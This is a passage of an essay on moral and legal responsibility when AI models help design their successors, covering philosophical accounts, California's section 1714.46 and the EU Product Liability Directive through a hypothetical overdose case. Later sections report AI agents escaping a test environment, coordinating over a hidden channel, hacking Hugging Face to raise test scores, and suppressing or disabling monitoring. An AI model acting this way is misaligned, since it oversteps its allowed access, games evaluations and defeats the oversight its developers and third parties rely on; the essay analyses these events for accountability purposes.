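Those people controlled something, and Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to say exactly what. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give such that:

1. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

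Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region, out of contact, and it bombs a particular target. The commander did not control that outcome, because in similar situations the weapon would have bombed something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether the weapon was sent, and so whether any target might be bombed. Himmelreich calls the possibility that some target is bombed a probabilistic outcome, and he thinks control over it is enough for responsibility.

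Himmelreich's simplest example is a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two victims at random. No one would excuse the killer because the machine made the selection. The killer has evil intentions, so he adds a case with good ones. A mountain rescue commander orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander may not deserve blame, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

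Himmelreich points out that three plausible claims about the weapon cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control the particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

He gives up the last one, so his commander is responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, the developer controlled whether to train model B on text that model A had filtered and people had barely checked, but not whether the filter removed dosing tables or something harmless. On this view, the developer is therefore responsible for taking the risk.

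Suppose two developers use the same approval rule, and one developer's model injures a patient while the other's, by luck, does not. On Himmelreich's account, both are responsible for the same thing. Many philosophers would accept this because they think luck should make no difference to blame. But it may be less than the patient wants, because no one is then to blame for the injury itself, which is the blame Matthias said was missing.

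This control is also weak. "Some target is bombed or none is" covers every possible result of the patrol, so controlling it amounts to little more than controlling whether the patrol happens. The question is then whether the risk was worth taking. A developer that tested its filters well, and whose model helped many more patients than it harmed, might have a good defence.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

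The tracing principle offers a way to hold someone responsible for the harm itself. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be unable to brake in time or even to see the danger. We still blame the driver for the injury because it traces back to a choice to drink, made while sober and knowing that driving would follow. If someone else had secretly drugged the driver's tea, tracing would clear the driver and place responsibility on that person.

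When model B gave the wrong dose, no one at the developer could have stepped in, and by then no one could have noticed the missing tables. But that ignorance resulted from earlier choices. The managers chose to let engineers rely on summaries, and the engineer then chose not to open the discarded pages. If the managers knew that AI-written summaries often left out important details, they resemble the drunk driver. If they had compared a thousand summaries with the actual filters and found almost no omissions, they are more like a driver who took a medicine whose label did not mention drowsiness.

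The standard theory traces responsibility for a harm to an earlier choice by the person who caused it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this theory to groups of people and machines. Its example is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. The pilot is supposed to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, and so has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this duty can be responsible for a later crash. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility traces to that person instead.

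Inside a company, tracing runs into the problem of many hands. The engineer relied on the rule, the managers who wrote it relied on someone's assessment of the summaries, and the executives who wanted faster training relied on the managers, so the blame may fall on no one in particular. A defender of tracing can answer that a decision to delegate, unlike a small contribution to the work, usually needs someone's authority, which fewer people have. This answer is strong if there was one decision, but weaker if the developer delegated gradually. If it first let the model draft filters, then stopped reading the short ones, and a year later stopped reading any, no one may ever have decided on the final arrangement.

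### How many generations tracing can span

The philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that tracing often fails because people cannot foresee where their choices will lead. In his best-known example, a teenager named Jeff deliberately turns himself into a jerk to become popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees with needless cruelty and does not notice anything wrong. His cruelty traces back to the earlier choice, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals.

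Suppose model B then writes the filter for model C, and model C writes the filter for model D, which injures a patient in the same way. Whether the engineer who approved the original filter is responsible for this injury depends partly on whether the approval helped cause it. If model B discarded dosing tables because it had never learned what they were for, the approval did help cause the injury. If any model trained by the same methods would have made the same mistake, the approval does not help explain what model D did.

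Later harms are also harder to foresee. The engineer might have expected a bad filter to harm model B, but probably not to teach model B to write bad filters. But the managers wrote a rule for every filter, and could have foreseen that unchecked faults might pass from one model to the next.

People also make new choices along the way. Someone authorised the training of models C and D, and could have asked for better tests each time. The injury then traces to the most recent person who had the power to intervene and enough information to see why they should, so there is often no need to go back to model A. The relevant length of the chain is therefore the number of models the company has built since a person last made an informed choice, which never exceeds one if someone makes such a choice in every generation.

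For a specific fault such as the missing tables, tracing can probably reach back through only one or two generations without an informed choice. Beyond that, the engineer's original approval is a remote cause of an injury that no one could have described in advance. Blame for a general danger can extend over more generations. Executives who start recursive self-improvement knowing that they will be unable to follow or stop it can foresee their loss of control, so the number of generations does not excuse them. But they are to blame for starting something dangerous, and that decision would not explain why a particular patient received a particular dose, so the objection to Himmelreich's account applies here too.

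### Meaningful human control

It would be better to keep the chain from growing than to argue later about its length. The principle of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the principle into two conditions that designers can aim for. Both conditions are adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, according to which people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

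The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It had learned to detect the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

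Model A's filter mistakes dosing tables for junk, just as the image classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. To meet the tracking condition, a company would have to test each filter on valuable pages that look like junk, as well as on typical pages. It would also have to test the successor, because a filter can do what its makers want and still leave the next model with a dangerous weakness.

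The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. At a company that lets models build models, someone must therefore understand how model A's work is likely to change model B, and must know that others may justifiably hold them responsible for the result. A signature alone does not meet this condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be present, and even able to intervene, without having meaningful control. They add that designers owe users a system they can inspect. By that standard, the developer failed the engineer by providing a summary that did not mention the tables.

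These conditions are better at describing a well-run system than at settling who is to blame for a bad one. If no one understood what the filter would do to model B, the tracing condition was not met, and a responsibility gap seems to open in just such cases. A defender can reply that it is wrong to use a system that fails the conditions, and that whoever decided to use it is to blame. This may be true, but it makes them responsible for running a risk, as Himmelreich's commander is.

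Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, provided that the goals are human ones. A filter that reliably carried out a developer's wish to save money at patients' expense could meet this standard, though it would at least be clear who was to blame.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers argue that the people involved should take responsibility for harm even when they are not to blame for it. Trystan Goetze holds that this applies to people who design computer systems, because they are morally entangled with the systems that cause the harm. Parents are in a similar position when their young child breaks a neighbour's window. Even if they supervised the child well, it would be odd for them to say that the damage had nothing to do with them.

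In the version of the data-filter case where everyone took reasonable care, the engineer and the developer would owe the patient more than a bystander would. They should acknowledge the injury, help to explain it and try to repair the damage. The comparison with parents is less helpful for large companies. A child has one or two parents, but hundreds of people may have worked on model B, and someone who improved its grammar is hardly as entangled with the overdose as the engineer is. Entanglement is also harder to see when another system made the one that did the harm.

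Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) whether people can make themselves responsible by a speech act, much as they can give permission by consenting. He rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. In his view, people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, by taking on a duty to explain and justify what happened.

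An executive could therefore close part of the gap by publicly promising to answer for every model the company releases, whoever or whatever designed it. But the promise is voluntary, and the executives with the most to explain may be the least willing to make it. A company could also press a junior employee to make the promise, which would give it a willing scapegoat.

### Answering without being to blame

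In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that some people are answerable whether or not they agree to be. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. She cannot review every message without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set its aims and limits in advance, decide when it must consult her, inspect the overall pattern and revise her instructions.

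If a student complains, the leader owes an answer. She might justify the pattern by showing that the refusals were right. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions were inadequate but arguing that no one could reasonably have expected her to see this. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. Baum and colleagues call this duty to answer "strict moral answerability" because, like strict liability in law, it does not depend on fault.

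The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid for good reasons, and that they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies, and Baum and colleagues agree, that the opportunity can come earlier. The group leader had a chance to take precautions against that type of harm when she set up the agent, even if she could not foresee the particular harm. This argument resembles tracing, but it depends on an earlier chance to take care rather than an earlier fault, so it can apply even when everyone was careful.

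In the careful version of the data-filter case, the developer would have to explain why it let a model write the filter, why reading 200 pages seemed enough and why its tests omitted kidney disease. The patient would be entitled to those answers even if no one could work out why model A chose its rule. Baum and colleagues also argue that holding one person more responsible does not make others less responsible. When two parties are answerable for the same harm, each owes a full account. This answers the problem of many hands better than tracing does, because adding people does not reduce what any of them owes.

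The theory does not yet fit an AI company very well. Baum and colleagues limit it to a single person overseeing one or more agents, and say it needs further work to cover several overseers, agents that negotiate with one another, or an institution acting as overseer. The developer is an institution with many overseers, and its agents write and review one another's work.

Giving answers may also not be enough. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability unless someone can impose a sanction. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. On their account, the developer could explain every decision to the patient's family, apologise and still not know whether it owed them money.

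## United States law: holding the developer liable for what its AI does

If the injury in the data-filter case had happened in California, the patient could sue the developer for compensation. It would be enough to prove that the developer or someone on its staff was negligent. The patient would not have to show that anyone deserved punishment, or settle whether model A was a tool or an agent. On one view, existing law is sufficient, because courts have long had to identify the people responsible for what complicated machines do.

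### The case for relying on existing law

California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defends this view in *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the state's legislators. The committee regards AI systems as tools that some people use and that affect other people. In its view, the only question in a lawsuit over harm by an AI system is which people or companies should answer for it. The committee borrows an argument about the early internet from the judge Frank Easterbrook, who thought a special "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse" because general legal principles can deal with most new problems.

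Courts already have some experience with lawsuits over harm involving AI. The committee cites cases about AI tools that allegedly discriminated against people, helped companies fix prices or led children to do harmful things. In each case, the plaintiffs based their claims on something people had done, such as designing the tool to sort people unfairly or carelessly letting children use it.

A company may gain little by blaming its AI, as a Canadian case shows. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It saw no difference between false information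 from a chatbot and from an ordinary web page.

Someone who thinks existing law suffices would treat the filter the same way. The developer would have been liable for a filter that an engineer wrote, so it should be liable for one that model A wrote. This seems right but incomplete. Air Canada's chatbot gave its false answer directly to the customer who relied on it, while model A's mistake reached the patient through another model, a software company, a hospital and a doctor.

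The Assembly committee also expects difficult cases, in which an AI tool does something that its owner did not want and that no one can trace to a human design choice. The filter is arguably such a case already, since no person chose to penalise pages full of numbers. The committee mentions that a very advanced system might create its own successor, but only as a distant possibility.

### What California's new section changes

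California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. The section defines artificial intelligence, removes one defence, and lists what defendants may still argue.

The section covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the data-filter case, this includes nearly everyone. The developer developed both models, the software company used model B and perhaps modified it, and the hospital and the doctor used the finished product. The section applies to all civil lawsuits, and its definition of AI includes search engines as well as the most advanced models.

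None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so they cannot use in court the excuse that Matthias's argument seems to offer. This may change little in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone in California had tried it.

What the section leaves alone matters more. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, complained that an earlier version might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted text protects exactly these three kinds of evidence:

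- **Causation.** The developer may argue that model B would have given the wrong dose even with the dosing tables in its training data.
- **Foreseeability.** The developer may argue that no reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm.
- **Comparative fault.** The developer may argue that the software company, the hospital or the doctor was also careless, so that it should bear only part of the blame.

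The section's drafting is a little untidy, because it describes evidence about causation and foreseeability as part of an "affirmative defense". That term normally means a reason to excuse a defendant even if the plaintiff's claims are true, whereas causation is something the plaintiff has to prove in the first place. The intention is still clear enough. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that plaintiffs must establish every element of their claims just as before, and that defendants may present evidence against them.

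Successor design makes all three questions harder because it adds steps between a human decision and the injury, makes the details of the fault harder to predict, and brings in more parties who can blame one another. A developer barred from arguing that "model A did it on its own" may still argue that no reasonable person would have expected model A to write such a rule. A judge can tell these arguments apart, but the two might sound much the same to a jury.

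The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an earlier analysis by another committee, which expected defendants to argue that their AI had acted unforeseeably and said the bill "seeks to foreclose" that argument. The final text, however, expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. I think a developer can still use most of the argument from unpredictability, provided it argues that people could not have foreseen what the AI did, rather than that the AI acted independently.

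### Whether the section reaches the older model

The wording leaves some doubt about models that build other models. The ban concerns "the artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. If the patient's lawyers complained only about model B, the developer might argue that the section does not stop it from blaming model A.

The lawyers could avoid this by alleging that both models caused the injury. Model A fits the definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It inferred from its instructions how to write a filter, and the filter changed the training data. The section does not require the AI to cause the harm directly, so a court would probably apply the ban to Model A as well.

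Under comparative fault, a developer might try to assign part of the blame to model A itself. Defendants may present evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and Air Canada had called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Suppose a jury valued the patient's injury at $1 million and blamed model A for 40% of it. If model A counted as an entity that had to bear its own share, the patient could lose $400,000, because model A has no money. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would bring back the defence that the section removes. If another company had supplied model A, the developer could instead present evidence of that company's fault.

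### Negligence, element by element

Section 1714.46 does not create a right to compensation. TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, but the Assembly committee replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged. The patient would therefore still need an established kind of claim, most obviously negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and causation.

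Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. Under section 1714 of the Civil Code, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care or skill. The developer might argue that it never dealt with the patient, but it supplied model B for use in other companies' products and tested it on medical questions, so it can hardly claim that it hadn't considered patients.

Breach depends on which precaution the developer should have taken. A defendant breaches its duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, so the court has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

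*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose one filter in a thousand has a fault that leads to a $5 million injury. The expected loss is then $5,000 per filter. In the earlier example, an engineer who read 200 discarded pages had about a 2% chance of seeing a dosing table. Reading them would reduce the expected loss by about $100 and might cost $300 of the engineer's time. Adding kidney patients to the tests of model B might cost $1,000 and expose the fault 80% of the time, which would reduce the expected loss by $4,000. On these invented numbers, it was careless to leave out the test, but this fault alone would not make it careless to leave the pages unread. Reading the sample would also catch more common faults, so a court might still blame the engineer for not looking.

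To prove causation in a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the failure more likely than not caused the harm. The patient could probably show this for the missing test, but not for the unread pages. This is another reason for the patient's lawyers to focus less on the engineer who signed the approval and more on the people who chose the tests. They would also need to show that model B gave the wrong dose because the tables were missing, which may require access to the developer's data and a good deal of computing power.

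The developer might add that model A's choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury. Such arguments work best when the later act is deliberate and unexpected. If an outside contractor had sabotaged the filter, for example, the developer might escape liability. But treating model A's choice as an independent act looks very much like the defence that California has removed. The developer can still cite what model A did to explain the sequence of events, but it should not be able to treat model A as the responsible person.

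All of this assumes that somebody was careless. If everyone had been careful, the patient would probably lose. Negligence law allows that result, since some injuries happen despite reasonable care. People who find that result unacceptable when a company profits from the risk usually propose some form of liability without fault.

### What developers have warned about

The developer's best argument may be that it could not have foreseen the harm. Warnings that AI companies have published weaken that argument, though how much depends on the warning.

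Anthropic filed documents for its sale of shares in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that increasingly autonomous AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A claimant could show these warnings to a jury as proof that the company had thought about the danger.

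Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably answer that a company selling shares has to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages doing so, on risks ranging from losing key staff to threats to humanity, and a list that long does not show that the company expected any one of them. The subject of the warning also matters, since an AI system that takes harmful actions on its own is a different danger from one that gives a bad answer because some pages were missing from its training data.

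OpenAI's disclosures are more specific. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites two of them in a lawsuit against the company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that knows this and still relies on one model to review another's work can foresee that the review might fail.

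A developer may have been warned that misalignment, meaning behaviour it did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. That warning would matter a great deal if model A habitually misled its overseers and passed the habit on to model B, because the developer could then foresee both the kind of fault and the way it spread. The warning is less useful in the data-filter case, because model A was not hiding anything and model B's fault came from never having seen the tables, not from a bad habit it picked up from model A.

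For an ordinary mistake like that, routine evidence about reliability may matter more. OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents fail would make it hard for the company to argue that a defective filter was unforeseeable, since anyone who gives important work to a system with that record should expect some errors.

Companies that decide to publish less would gain only a little protection, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, not just on what this developer admitted. Once Anthropic or OpenAI has publicly described a danger, a claimant can argue that every competent developer should have known of it. If a developer's own staff had warned in an internal report that summaries often left out important details, that report could decide the case, but an outsider might never learn of it without a lawsuit.

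### Treating the model like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for what its employees do wrong in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If the engineer was negligent, the developer has to pay, and the patient need not show that the developer's managers also made a mistake.

This rule is harder to apply to model A, which cannot itself be negligent in the ordinary legal sense. Employers are also generally not liable for acts outside the scope of an employee's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asks whether owners of rogue AI systems will claim that their systems acted outside that scope. The argument would not help the developer in the data-filter case, because model A was doing the job it had been given. It might appeal more to a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers, although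 section 1714.46 would bar the argument if it amounted to blaming the agents' autonomy.

The committee also cites *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, an article by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. Ayres and Balkin note that many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. Because today's AI systems do not have intentions as people do, a company might escape liability by using an AI system for work that a person would otherwise have done. They propose to judge AI systems by objective standards instead. A court could presume that the system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, ask whether its behaviour met a standard of reasonable care, or apply strict liability. The people and companies behind the system would be the ones held liable.

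Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. In the United States, a public official who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin think it makes little sense for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no freedom of speech to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product made by a chain of people, all of whom the law can encourage to reduce the risk.

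Two versions of this proposal give different results in the data-filter case. Under one, a court could compare model A's work with that of a competent person. Someone who knew medicine would probably not have written a rule that threw away dosing tables, so model A's work would fall short. The developer would then be liable, much as an employer is for an employee's work, even if all of its staff had been careful.

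Alternatively, the court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risks of using model A. Ayres and Balkin's emphasis on the people behind the technology suggests this reading, which is close to ordinary negligence. Under it, a careful developer would not be liable. The choice between the two readings determines who bears the loss in the cases where a responsibility gap seems most likely.

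The employer-style reading is useful when AI systems help design their successors, because the patient would not need to reconstruct how model B was built. A court could ask whether a competent adviser would have recommended a healthy adult's dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The answer is no, regardless of which model wrote the filter or how many generations came before. The court would still have to decide whose "employee" model B was, since the hospital was using it and the developer had made it.

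There may also be no competent person to compare the AI with on the whole job, because no one could read and sort the billions of pages that go into a large model. Courts would have to judge a smaller task that a person might do, such as writing one rule or answering one question. A developer could then fairly object that a small share of such tasks will go wrong however well the system works.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

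These questions have begun to reach the courts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the safety filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. It also alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, in search of data that would raise their test scores. LASST also argues that OpenAI had warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*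 (2026), the complaint alleges that the company took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, a few days before the attack.

The suit relies on three California laws. The state's computer crime law forbids accessing a computer system knowingly and without permission, or causing someone else's system to be accessed that way. The Unfair Competition Law allows LASST to sue over unlawful business practices if it has suffered an injury of its own. LASST cites the third law, section 1714.46, to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

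LASST is asking the court to bar OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents that OpenAI develops or uses. LASST is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Even without the autonomy defence in its way, LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning the truth. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to the complaint, some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If a court treated that reasoning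 as the company's knowledge, it would come closer to judging the agents as if they were employees. Otherwise, LASST would have to prove what particular people at OpenAI knew.

LASST may also have trouble showing that it was injured itself. Hugging Face is the obvious victim but is not part of the suit. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. Section 1714.46 applies where an AI system allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST merely chose to respond.

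The case is thus a test of whether a company can distance itself from what its agents do. It will not settle who is responsible for a model that another model helped to design, because the alleged harm came from the agents' own actions. Two later lawsuits go further in what they ask for:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main claim | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | September 29 | OpenAI broke the computer crime law through its agents | An order against unauthorised access |
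| Four nonprofit groups | November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business use unlawful and dangerous practices | A freeze on developing the most advanced models |
| California's attorney general | November 16 | OpenAI misled the public and put it at risk | Changes to the company's practices, and the profits from those it finds risky |

The nonprofit groups' suit comes closest to addressing successor design. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups list recursive self-improvement among five practices they call unlawful. But they challenge the practice as a whole, so a court could decide the case without tracing an injury through a chain of models.

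The attorney general relies partly on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations. The company's spokesperson answered that the suit singled out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. Saying that the whole industry has the problem is a weak defence on foreseeability, because it suggests that any competent developer would know about it.

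Lawsuits like these can affect how companies build successors before a judge rules. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for an order barring it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Such a pause would help an injured patient less than compensation would, and compensation is not the main aim of any suit in the table.

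### When one company builds with another's agent

Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that customers and users might bring claims over the actions of rogue agents, and that the legal framework for such claims is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company is also unsure how far its contracts would protect it. Companies have reasons to overstate legal risks to investors, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent this one when courts have said so little about it.

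Contracts matter most when the developer of a new model uses an agent from another company. In the data-filter case, one company made both models, so any compensation came out of the same budget. If the developer had instead rented model A from a provider, section 1714.46 would cover both companies, because the provider developed model A and the developer used it. The patient could sue either or both, and neither could argue in its defense that model A had caused the harm autonomously.

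The provider's terms of service might determine which of the two companies finally pays. Suppose the terms made the developer responsible for checking everything the agent wrote, and limited the provider's liability to the past year's fees, which came to $100,000. If the developer had to pay the patient $5 million, it could recover at most $100,000 from the provider under the contract, even if model A was badly designed. The patient never agreed to those terms, so they would not normally limit the patient's claim against the provider.

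The terms would also be evidence against the developer. A developer that had agreed to check all the agent's output would struggle to argue that it was reasonable to approve a filter after reading only a summary. The provider would use the clause to argue that the developer was mostly at fault.

A provider may not be able to rely on a clause requiring customers to check its agent's work if it knows that they do not. Reuters describes Anthropic's agents as designed to run autonomously for days at a time, and customers would have little reason to buy such an agent if they had to read everything it writes. If a provider advertised its agent as a replacement for human labour but its terms required a human to check every line, a court could reasonably question whether the provider expected customers to follow those terms.

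## European Union law: product liability when one model shapes another

A negligence claim would probably fail if everyone at the developer had been careful, but in the European Union the patient could still win. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes companies strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

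A directive works through national laws, and the 27 member states have until December 9 to pass theirs. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to pass their laws in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since.

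If a state misses the deadline, the patient generally could not rely on the Directive against a private company there. The state's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the patient might be able to sue the state for the delay.

### What the patient has to prove

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the patient must prove that a product was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product. The directive's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, list AI systems as an example, whether customers install the software or use it over the internet.

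The developer's lawyers might reply that the patient was harmed by information, which the recitals exclude along with e-books and media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim against an Austrian newspaper. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Model B is different because no author wrote its answer. Software produced the dose for this patient, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage when it runs. A court would probably accept the claim, although the Directive does not expressly deal with advice from a chatbot.

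A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what its users need, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers therefore cannot use Matthias's argument from unpredictability to avoid this liability.

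The public can surely expect that a product advising hospital staff will not recommend a healthy adult's dose for a patient with failing kidneys. It would make no difference whether the engineer had read 200 discarded pages or none. The software company also could not protect itself just by telling doctors to check every answer, because under the recitals a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

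The Directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

The Directive covers the patient's medical bills and lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows it, but not purely financial loss. If model A's filter had removed tax tables instead, and someone had lost €50,000 by following model B's advice, they could not have recovered the money under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Companies cannot claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against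 OpenAI.

### Which companies have to pay

The patient could sue the software company as the manufacturer of the hospital product, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, model B. Each would owe the patient the full amount. If the developer were based outside the EU, the patient could also sue the company that imported the model or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The hospital and the doctor are not manufacturers, so any claim against them would depend on other national rules, such as negligence.

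In California, the developer could ask a jury to assign part of the blame to the doctor. Under the Directive, the doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law might let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital. Contracts cannot limit the patient's claim either.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees the documents. The developer may have to compile evidence into a new document if the existing records are too scattered. In the data-filter case, the patient could ask for the filter's code, the summary the engineer read and the results of the tests on model B. But a court can only order disclosure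 of evidence the developer has, so the patient could not see the discarded pages if no one kept them.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer disobeys the order, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The law firm Freshfields connects these safety rules with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which sets standards for the training data of high-risk systems. If those standards applied to the hospital product, the missing dosing tables might help prove a defect.

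The patient may be able to leave the filter out of the case. The defect is that model B recommends dangerous doses for people with kidney disease, and the patient's lawyers could show this by asking it the same question again. An overdose is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes, so the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. No one would have to prove that model A removed the tables or that their absence explains the wrong answer, as is also true under Ayres and Balkin's employer-style standard.

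This approach is less useful if model B gives the wrong dose only occasionally, or if the developer has since changed it. The patient could then rely on a presumption. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that each point to be presumed is likely. Suppose a national court normally had to be about 90% sure, and the patient's experts could show only a 60% chance that model B's defect had caused the injury. The patient would normally lose, but with the presumption would probably win unless the developer could rebut it. These percentages are illustrative, since the Directive does not put a number on "likely".

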